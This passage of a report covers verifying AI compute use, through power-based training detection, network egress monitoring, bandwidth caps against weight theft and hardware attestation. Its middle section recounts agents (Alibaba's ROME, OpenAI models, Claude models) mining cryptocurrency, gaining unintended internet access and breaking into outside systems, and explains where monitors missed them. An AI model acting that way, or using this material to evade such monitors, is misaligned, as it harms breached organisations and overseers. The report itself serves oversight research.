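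Suppose the verifier monitors a cluster of 100,000 GPUs and has enough staff to investigate ten alarms a day. Each GPU could then cause only one false alarm every 10,000 days (about 27 years) on average, which is about 27,000 times less often than in Kimpson's test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor is this reliable, the verifier would need about 720,000 GPU-hours of permitted work without a false alarm. The cluster produces that much data in just over seven hours, but it is hard to be sure that nobody was training during that time.

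### Combining evidence over time and across chips

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. If the classifier's errors in Rahman and Tajdari's study were independent, requiring three flagged windows in a row would reduce 367,000 flags an hour to about 340 alarms an hour. The classifier would still catch about 97% of undisguised training in any given 90 seconds.

But errors often persist from one window to the next. If 3% of the GPUs run an inference service that the classifier always mistakes for training, the classifier will flag those GPUs, about 3,000 of them, in every window. The verifier may need to investigate that service only once, though, if it can later confirm that the service hasn't changed.

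*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a more careful way to combine evidence over time, using simulated readings from a power meter for a whole facility. The method gives each five-minute window a score for how strongly the power repeats. It compares the score with those of 5,000 windows from a facility without a large training run to get p, the probability of a score at least that high by chance. It then converts p into a factor:

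e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 gives 0.7. The monitor multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If the windows are independent and there is no large training run, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 0.1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. Two windows with the strongest possible score are enough for an alarm, so an obvious training run could be detected within ten minutes.

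The test produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. It caught 44% of runs with the most effective disguise within an hour and 87% within a day. In a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, that disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%.

Much of the improvement over per-GPU alarms comes from running one test for the whole site instead of 100,000 separate ones. If the verifier restarted the test every day, a site could expect a false alarm roughly once every three years. However, the simulation may overstate independence over time, since a real facility could have the same unusual background load for weeks.

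A shared meter also makes synchronised training easier to detect. When N GPUs train in step, their combined power swings grow in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with √N. The signal-to-noise ratio for 100,000 synchronised GPUs is therefore about 316 times that for one.

The advantage is much smaller if the hidden job uses only part of the cluster. With 1,000 GPUs training among 100,000, the signal at the facility meter is about 3.2 times (1,000 / √100,000) as clear as for a single GPU on its own meter. On a rack meter with all 72 GPUs training, it would be about 8.5 times as clear. Both figures assume that every GPU has the same swing and background fluctuation, and that the other GPUs are not synchronised. A declared training job next to the hidden one would make the signal much harder to find. A verifier would therefore want meters on racks or rows as well as on the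 whole site.

Sources other than training can also produce regular signals. The A100's power controller causes a slow oscillation whenever its load varies, and processing a large batch of documents can repeat much as training does. A verifier could keep a list of known signals for each site, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves, but an operator who knew the list could try to hide training behind one of them.

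All of this depends on the power swings reaching the meter. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth them out, but the verifier could then place a second meter between the battery and the chips. That would not help at a site like Meta's, where the GPUs themselves keep their power draw steady by running dummy calculations during gaps in the real work.

### From single GPUs to a frontier cluster

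The experiments differ greatly from frontier training in size and timing. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the other two studies used a single GPU. The facility-level results come entirely from simulation.

Larger jobs may well be easier to recognise. On a single A100, the training cycle changes power draw by only about 0.4%, because there is no gradient exchange. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, even with disguises it had not been trained on. They attribute this partly to the pattern of traffic over NVLink, but none of their nine readings measures NVLink directly, so the classifier could only have detected the traffic's side effects.

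Long training steps could be a more serious obstacle. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, and Kimpson calculated detection rates only from windows with at least one complete step. Meta's largest run had steps of about 20 seconds, so no five-second window could contain a whole step, and most would contain no update at all. The backward pass might still be enough to identify training, but neither study tested this.

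The facility detector has a similar problem. It searches for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times per second, but a 20-second step repeats only 0.05 times per second. The detector would need about 100 minutes to observe as many steps as it now does in five. Shorter cycles within each step, such as those from micro-batches, might allow faster detection.

If an agreement permits small training runs, the verifier has to estimate how large a run is as well as recognise it as training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines this separate problem.

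Reinforcement learning may be the hardest kind of training to recognise, and none of the three experiments included it. Much of it consists of generating text with the same software that companies use to serve customers. Generation took 49 to 58% of each step in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) and 65 to 72% in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). In one of the second paper's tests, the GPUs generated text for about 134 seconds and then spent 31 seconds updating the model. A 30-second window would usually look like inference, but a monitor that watched the same chips for several minutes should also catch the update.

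Even that doesn't work if generation and training run on different chips. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that recent systems increasingly run the two in parallel this way. The chips that generate text may never perform a backward pass, and they made up about four-fifths of the chips in the Beam model's reinforcement learning. A classifier could correctly identify what each of those chips was doing and still miss most of the compute in the training run. To link the chips to the run, a verifier would have to trace where their output goes and where they get new versions of the model.

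## Detecting anomalous traffic from a training cluster

Readings from a chip can show that it is busy, but only network data shows where its traffic goes. Monitoring for theft or intruders usually means looking for anomalies in that traffic, which are departures from a stated baseline. For example, 3 Gb/s of outbound traffic is an anomaly on a link that normally carries between 0.5 and 1 Gb/s.

Detecting an anomaly does not identify its cause, which could be a fault (such as a backup job that keeps restarting), a policy violation (an engineer copying data to a personal account), an attack (an intruder stealing a model), or something harmless (a new customer). Detection can also miss real problems. An intruder who copies files slowly enough may never cause an anomaly, and a violation that was already under way when engineers recorded the baseline will look normal.

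### Normal traffic

Internal training traffic is heavy and repeats with every step, while edge traffic is far lighter, even at a site that serves millions of users.

nacicankaya estimates the edge traffic of a 256-GPU unit that serves a language model, using throughput figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the unit's 32 servers, 6 process prompts and 26 generate text at about 14,800 tokens per second each, or 385,000 tokens per second in total. A common format for streaming answers wraps each token in labels, which brings it to about 250 bytes:

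385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

If every unit sent 0.77 Gb/s to the outside world, 100,000 GPUs would send about 300 Gb/s in total. At 400 Gb/s per GPU, each unit's compute network can carry about 130,000 times the 0.77 Gb/s that the unit would send out.

The estimate depends heavily on the format, because the text of a token is only about 4 of the 250 bytes. Without the labels, the unit would send 12 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart's figure for serving text, which appears to count only the text, works out to 1.4 Mb/s for 256 GPUs. An operator therefore has to measure the baseline at its own site, and a change of format could shift it by a factor of 60 even if the chips' workload stayed the same.

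A unit that only trains sends no answers to users. Sending its nine basic readings per GPU to an outside monitoring service takes about 0.3 Mb/s. A run with 20 trillion tokens needs roughly 80 TB of text. If 50,000 GPUs stream it in over 14 days, each 256-GPU unit receives about 2.7 Mb/s, though operators often load the data into local storage beforehand. The steady edge traffic of a training unit should therefore be a few megabits per second at most, mainly inbound, which is hundreds of times less than that of a serving unit.

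Some training sites have much more external traffic than this. A site that copied a 4 TB checkpoint to another site every half hour would send an average of 18 Gb/s. Reinforcement learning can also generate a lot of outbound traffic if the training environments run on computers elsewhere. A useful baseline therefore specifies the type of work as well as the link, the direction and the averaging period.

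### What a monitor can check

The simplest check compares each destination with an approved list. A training site may need to contact only a code repository, a time server and a few storage systems, so any other destination is an anomaly, however little data is sent. The check is therefore useful for catching small thefts, such as a stolen password, which fits in a single packet. It works poorly with sampled traffic records, because sampling one packet in 10,000 would usually miss such a small transfer.

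A list of approved destinations works less well at a site with thousands of customers, who all have their own reasons to contact new addresses. It also covers only the next machine on the route, so if an approved server can reach the internet, the monitor has to watch that server's outbound traffic too. And a large public hosting service may be a legitimate destination even when the account receiving the data is not.

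Volume checks flag transfers that are too large, and their sensitivity depends on the baseline. Stealing a 4 TB copy of a model evenly over a day adds 370 Mb/s of traffic. At a training site that normally sends 115 Mb/s of telemetry, outbound traffic would more than quadruple. At a serving site that sends 300 Gb/s, with daily averages that vary by 5%, the copy would add only about a fortieth of the normal variation. A serving site therefore needs separate baselines for each server or service. For example, a storage server that holds model parameters does not need to send anything directly outside the site.

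Timing can reveal suspicious transfers even when their size is ordinary. Connections to the same outside address every ten minutes, day and night, are probably automated. Investigators can also trace the cause of an alarm by comparing the time of a suspicious connection with when particular jobs ran. If bursts on an edge link repeat at the same interval as training steps, the site may be exchanging gradients with another site.

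The remaining check is for changes in which machines communicate with each other. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 5 billion possible pairs, but each GPU regularly exchanges data with only a small set of others. A server that suddenly contacts hundreds of machines, or tries many ports on one machine, may be probing for a way in. However, these sets also change whenever a job restarts or moves to different servers. At Meta's expected failure rate of one every 18 minutes, a monitor without access to the job scheduler's records would raise false alarms all day.

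### Limits on outbound bandwidth

An operator can also cap the rate at which data leaves, so that even an undetected thief needs a long time. The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the rate:

| Outbound rate | 1 TB of parameters | 4 TB of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 5.3 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 1 year |
| 100 bit/s | 2,500 years | 10,000 years |

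The lowest rate is roughly how fast nacicankaya thinks an operator could still covertly send data past a strict device at the edge. A thief who accepted a slightly worse model could store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, cutting all these times to a quarter.

Limits have to apply to the whole site as well as to its parts. Suppose each 256-GPU serving unit has a limit of 1 Gb/s and normally uses 0.77 Gb/s. A thief who controls one unit can use the remaining 0.23 Gb/s to copy 1 TB in 9.7 hours, but one who controls all 391 units of a 100,000-GPU site can do it in about a minute and a half. A strict limit is much easier to set at a site used only for training, or on the systems that store the parameters, than on servers that handle user requests.

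Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it introduced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model parameters. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy a model before being detected. It added that introducing the limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its detection of other problems.

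The announcement gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It does not mention the bandwidth limits, so it is unclear how far Anthropic has tightened them. The two measures complement each other because a default block stops unapproved connections and a bandwidth limit slows theft through approved ones.

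*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, advises companies to keep all copies of a model's parameters on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which someone could extract the parameters. Keeping fewer copies also makes anomalies easier to find, because fewer machines have a legitimate reason to send files as large as the parameters. The report defines five security levels, and a company at level 4 should withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy names that level and recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive.

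### Alarms in real incidents

In several recent incidents, AI agents (models that can run code and use other software) took unauthorised actions on networks. These incidents show which signals raise an alarm in practice and how late they do so, although the agents were not trying to steal their own parameters.

#### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an Alibaba model that carries out software tasks. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe or access internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker.

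The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall alert times with its system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the agent's logs contained the commands responsible. The agent had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside Alibaba's network, though neither action was part of its tasks.

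The firewall detected a policy violation but could not identify whether a fault, an intruder or the model itself had caused it. Finding the cause required a second set of records with accurate timestamps. The paper does not report how long the activity lasted before the first alert or how long the investigation took.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other messages and gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended.

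Staff and monitoring tools detected parts of this activity several times. An internal team saw some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know their significance. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep in the research environment. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, another alert led staff to discover that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

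The agents regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained access. It was triggered by unusual identity and permission requests, not by the volume or destination of outbound traffic. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Hugging Face had found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected it earlier that week. The company's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

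OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections to approved destinations and added detection of intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI states that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a test on a new incident, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from studying this one in detail.

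#### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. No alarm had gone off at Anthropic, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed the access.

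The models had believed they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which an outside company had built, was connected to the internet by mistake. Because the network's configuration allowed the traffic, a monitor that checked traffic against that configuration would have found nothing wrong. Checking it against the stated design, which had no internet access, could have raised an alarm at the first outside connection. In one run, the model scanned about 9,000 outside targets, which would stand out in almost any log of network connections. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a closer review of network logs could have exposed the problem sooner.

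A fourth case took longer to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

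| Incident | Start of unauthorised activity | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Unknown | Firewall alerts | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents regain internet access | 8 July 2026 | Unusual identity requests | 11 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, detected by the victim | 11 July 2026 | Several security signals combined | 5 days at most |
| Anthropic, earliest of three incidents | April 2026 | Search of old transcripts | About 3 months |
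| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Search of old transcripts | About 7 months |

Most of these environments were for testing, where companies had invested less in monitoring, so the delays may be longer than they would be for a theft from a well-guarded training cluster. They are still a useful guide to how low a bandwidth limit has to be:

data lost = outbound rate × time until someone stops the transfer

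A thief could copy 119 TB in 11 days at 1 Gb/s, but only 119 GB at 1 Mb/s. Preventing the theft of a 1 TB model for 11 days would require an outbound bandwidth limit below 8.4 Mb/s, and preventing it for seven months would require a limit below about 0.4 Mb/s.

Fast detection matters even more when the harm does not depend on the volume of traffic. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious software package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a human if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It also asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the network while the evaluation runs.

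### Training together with little traffic

A verifier may also want to infer from low traffic between two sites that they are not training a model together. This inference was fairly safe when replicas of a model had to exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange is about 400 GB, so with 20-second steps each site has to send an average of 160 Gb/s.

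Newer methods communicate far less. In DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites exchange and combine their accumulated changes before continuing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard and colleagues, 2025) spread these exchanges over time and stored the changes in fewer bits. This cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold for models with billions of parameters, with similar quality. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of well-tuned DiLoCo relative to ordinary training improves as models grow. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) sent only the largest 1 to 3% of the changes, at two bits each.

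The table applies these ideas to the 200-billion-parameter model. The last row allows 12 bits for the position of each change, plus the two bits for its value.

| What each site sends | Data per exchange | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients at every step, 16 bits each | 400 GB | 160 Gb/s |
| All changes every 100 steps, 16 bits each | 400 GB | 1.6 Gb/s |
| All changes every 100 steps, 4 bits each | 100 GB | 0.4 Gb/s |
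| The largest 3% of changes every 100 steps, 14 bits each | 10.5 GB | 42 Mb/s |

The third method would add about 0.4 Gb/s of edge traffic, roughly half of what a single 256-GPU serving unit sends. A site with 5,000 GPUs that also served users would normally send about 15 Gb/s, so the increase could easily go unnoticed. Adding labels around the text also removes the wide gap that Scher and Thiergart found between compressed gradients and text. Their 13 MB/s of gradients for 128 GPUs is only about a quarter of what those GPUs would send at nacicankaya's 250 bytes per token.

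The experiments used much smaller models than the one in the table, and training quality tends to suffer if sites go too long between exchanges, because their copies of the model diverge. The last row in particular is an extrapolation. Still, a verifier can't treat a few hundred megabits per second between two sites as evidence that they are training separately.

Much lower rates are better evidence against joint training. At 1 Mb/s, even the 10.5 GB exchange would take 23 hours, during which each site would complete about 4,200 steps. If reliable counters show that two sites exchanged data at a lower rate than this, joint training of a model this large by any of these methods is implausible. The verifier would also have to rule out indirect routes through a third site and staff carrying storage drives between buildings.

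Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out. A site that only generates text for a training run sends back mostly that text, at about 12 Mb/s for a 256-GPU unit running at DeepSeek's speed, which looks like traffic from serving users in a compact format. Inbound traffic is more revealing, because the site needs regular copies of the updated model. Receiving a 400 GB copy every hour would average about 0.9 Gb/s, and the transfers would be nearly identical in size. A verifier who monitored only outbound traffic would miss this pattern.

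### Encryption, bulk transfers and false alarms

Encryption hides the contents of traffic but leaves most of these checks intact. The monitor can still see addresses, volume and timing, though a route through an intermediary hides the final destination. It can't tell an encrypted backup from an encrypted copy of a model. nacicankaya argues that this matters less than one might expect at the edge of a data centre. Providers usually decrypt users' requests at a separate entry point closer to the users, so traffic at the building's boundary is often readable. Where it isn't, the operator normally has the keys and could give them to a verifier after a session ends, unless the keys stay in secure hardware that even the operator can't read.

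Legitimate bulk transfers are a bigger problem, because some of them contain exactly what a thief would want. A company that finishes training a 4 TB model and sends it to 20 other data centres has 80 TB of legitimate outbound traffic. An alarm on any transfer over 1 TB would go off 20 times, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. A better rule requires staff to register each large transfer in advance, with its source, destination, size and time. The monitor then subtracts registered transfers from the counters:

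unexplained traffic = measured outbound traffic − registered transfers − normal background

The tolerance for differences between registered and measured volumes has to be small. At 5%, 80 TB of legitimate transfers could conceal one extra 4 TB copy of the model. Checking each destination separately would help, since each should receive only 4 TB.

Even without bulk transfers, a monitor that checks each of a cluster's 25,000 four-GPU servers once an hour and wrongly flags 0.1% of the checks will raise 600 false alarms a day. Requiring two independent signals, such as a new destination and an unusual volume, would reduce this to about one every two days. But the signals are often related. A software update can make thousands of servers contact a new address and download large files at the same time.

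Too many false alarms also make it harder for staff to recognise a real one. OpenAI's responders correctly identified which test had caused the port sweep in June, but let it continue. Similarly, when Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false. Knowing which job caused an anomaly does not show that the anomaly is harmless, because an authorised job can do unauthorised things.

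OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing a small test costs little, but each half-hour pause in a training run on 100,000 GPUs would waste about $100,000 of chip time. An operator could instead cut off the suspicious connection at once and keep the GPUs running while staff investigate, as long as the job can continue without that connection.

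## Whether the operator's readings can be trusted

Most methods for measuring compute, recognising training and spotting unusual traffic use readings from equipment the operator controls. An engineer can usually trust those readings, but a verifier has to consider that the operator may have changed them, substituted old ones or left out some chips. Signatures made by the chip can prevent part of this, and some cloud companies already use software that checks them. The verifier's own power meter bypasses the operator's hardware and software, but on its own it sets only a loose limit on hidden compute.

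### From sensor to verifier

A GPU reading passes through several stages before a verifier sees it, and the operator has some influence over nearly all of them.

| Stage | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or counter | A circuit measures power, activity or temperature | The chip maker designs it, and the operator has physical access |
| GPU firmware | Low-level code on the chip turns the measurement into a reading | The chip maker writes and signs it |
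| Driver | Software on the server fetches the reading from the GPU | The chip maker writes it, but the operator can change it |
| Agent | A program gathers readings and sends them on | The operator installs and runs it |
| Collector | A remote system stores the readings | The operator, the chip maker or the verifier |

The readings are easiest to tamper with in the driver and the agent. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with administrator rights on a server can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log. Firmware is better protected, because a chip with Secure Boot runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that someone with physical access to the chip can sometimes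 defeat this check.

A verifier needs readings that are accurate (they match what the chip did), authentic (they come unaltered from the chip they name) and complete (they cover every chip for the whole period). A record can have one of these properties without the others. If an A100 signed its power readings, they would be authentic, but the sensor would still measure power only a quarter of the time.

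Completeness is the hardest property to establish from the readings alone. An operator could submit accurate, signed readings from 95,000 chips and leave out another 5,000 in the same building. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the unreported chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days. No check on the submitted readings would reveal the omission, so the verifier also needs an inventory of the site.

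### Protecting readings on the chip

A chip signs each reading with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the reading has been changed. But a signature does not prove that a reading is recent. In a replay, an operator records signed readings while a chip is idle and submits them again later. The verifier can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the chip has to include in each signed message. Alternatively, the chip could number its messages so that the verifier can detect repeats.

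Signatures add a manageable amount of data. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 added a 64-byte signature once per second, the signatures would take up about 0.55 TB a day, roughly half as much as the basic readings.

If the driver can alter a reading before the chip signs it, the chip will sign the altered value. The chip therefore needs a tamper-resistant read path, which is a protected route from the sensor to the signing circuit. The verifier also needs evidence that the code along this route is the approved version. Attestation provides it by having the chip sign a hash of the code it has loaded, which the verifier compares with a published reference value. NVIDIA's GPUs can already attest their firmware in this way, but neither tamper-resistant read paths nor attested firmware for monitoring existed in November 2026, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

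Attestation can also cover monitoring software on the server's CPU. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In 2025, the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing signed records of training that work this way. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken such environments on Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA does not claim that its equivalent for GPUs can withstand advanced physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne think the method may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but probably not against a state with unrestricted access to the machines. The method also doesn't stop the operator from running other software without producing a record.

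#### A separate processor in a sealed case

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a small "guarantee processor" that can inspect the data going in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

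The guarantee processor could be part of the AI chip, but new chips take years to develop and deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier development. A quicker option is to build the processor into the network card, which already handles data travelling between servers and can come from a different manufacturer. Cases that respond to tampering exist for small security processors, and in April 2025 four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. AI chips give off much more heat, so their cases would need a new design.

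#### Receipts for FLOP

Even a perfect operation count from each chip leaves the problem of deciding which counts belong to a given model. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips attach a receipt to the data they exchange:

1. Each chip is switched off long enough to clear its memory. When it restarts, it receives a new identifier and a FLOP count of zero.
2. Its guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose data has reached it, directly or through others, with a FLOP count for each.
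3. When the chip sends data, it sends the list first.
4. The receiving chip adds any new identifiers to its own list. If an identifier is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the list is the compute that could have contributed to the data. Keeping a separate count for each chip avoids double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the sum is correctly 3,000.

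Each entry takes 28 bytes. The count uses 12 of them, which is enough for any foreseeable training run. A list for a million chips would be about 28 MB, which is small compared with an exchange of gradients but large compared with many shorter messages between chips, so some devices would probably have to send a summary for a whole group.

The receipts depend on an accurate count of each chip's operations, which could come from performance counters, the code the chip executes or an estimate based on power. They also need a rule for data from outside, because a file could contain the results of an earlier training run. An auditor could inspect such data and approve its hash, or the system could hold it back for a set time. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and every restart from earlier results required a three-month wait, a chain of runs would take more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

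The receipts may also omit work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at generating training text. The European Commission, however, counts discarded samples toward a model's compute. So far, the scheme exists only as a design.

### Tests that do not trust the GPU

If a verifier can't trust a chip's own readings, it can give the chip a task and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues designed four tests of this kind for NVIDIA GPUs, each of which exercises a different part of the hardware:

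- A search puzzle requires the GPU to try many inputs until one produces a hash below a target value. The search uses many processing units in parallel and a lot of memory.
- A delay function is a long chain of calculations in which each needs the result of the last, so extra processors cannot shorten it.
- A matrix multiplication keeps the tensor cores busy.
- A memory test makes the GPU hash stored data at a speed that is possible only if the data is in the GPU's own memory.

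For the timed calculations, the verifier includes a fresh random value in each task so nobody can compute the answer in advance. It starts a timer, sends the task, checks the answer and subtracts the expected network delay. After several rounds, it compares the average time with a limit. Slow answers suggest that the chip is busy with something else, that it is less powerful than the operator declared, or that the operator has passed the task to another machine.

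In experiments, competition from other workloads and pressure on memory measurably changed timing. Monfared and colleagues nevertheless describe the tests as heuristic indicators that offer no guarantee against a determined operator. A fast, correct answer shows only that suitable hardware was available at that moment, not what the chip did before or afterwards, or which of several identical chips answered. The verifier could test all the declared chips at once to confirm that there are enough of them, but the operator might also own undeclared chips.

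Frequent testing also uses a lot of GPU time. A test that fully occupies each GPU for one second per minute takes up 1.7% of its time, equivalent to about 1,700 GPUs in a cluster of 100,000. The tests therefore seem more useful for occasionally checking that declared chips are present and idle than for measuring total compute.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service that became generally available in May 2026, is the closest thing to a deployed system of this kind. The operator installs an agent on each server, and the agent streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator can then see all its GPUs on one dashboard. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

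According to NVIDIA's documentation (2026), the agent collects each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors. It also monitors the server's processor, disks and network use, and records details of the drivers and the software containers in which programs run. It sends a description of the machine once, then again after any change, and sends the other readings repeatedly.

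Attestation gives little assurance that a GPU's power and utilisation readings are true. According to NVIDIA, the checks include the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, the state of the chip at start-up and while running, and low-level code that the driver loads onto the chip. The GPU signs these measurements, and the attestation service compares them with NVIDIA's reference values. A successful check is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but the power and utilisation readings pass through the driver on the server. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, attestation does not check that driver directly. The operator would have to attest it separately through the CPU.

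TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the service collects only telemetry. This is a significant limitation for tracking smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of older NVIDIA GPUs, including A100s and H100s, along regional trade routes.

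NVIDIA has developed software that estimates a GPU's location from telemetry and network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because congestion or an indirect route can delay a signal from a nearby server.

#### From an option to a requirement

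In December 2025, NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence as a software agent that customers could choose to install, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds". NVIDIA says the purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites in person.

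The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, about as many as a single large cluster. NVIDIA did not say how many GPUs the requirement applies to, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them the service covers, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out. NVIDIA also gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, specified no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

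The announcement followed a new BIS rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

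Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers fall under the restriction and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

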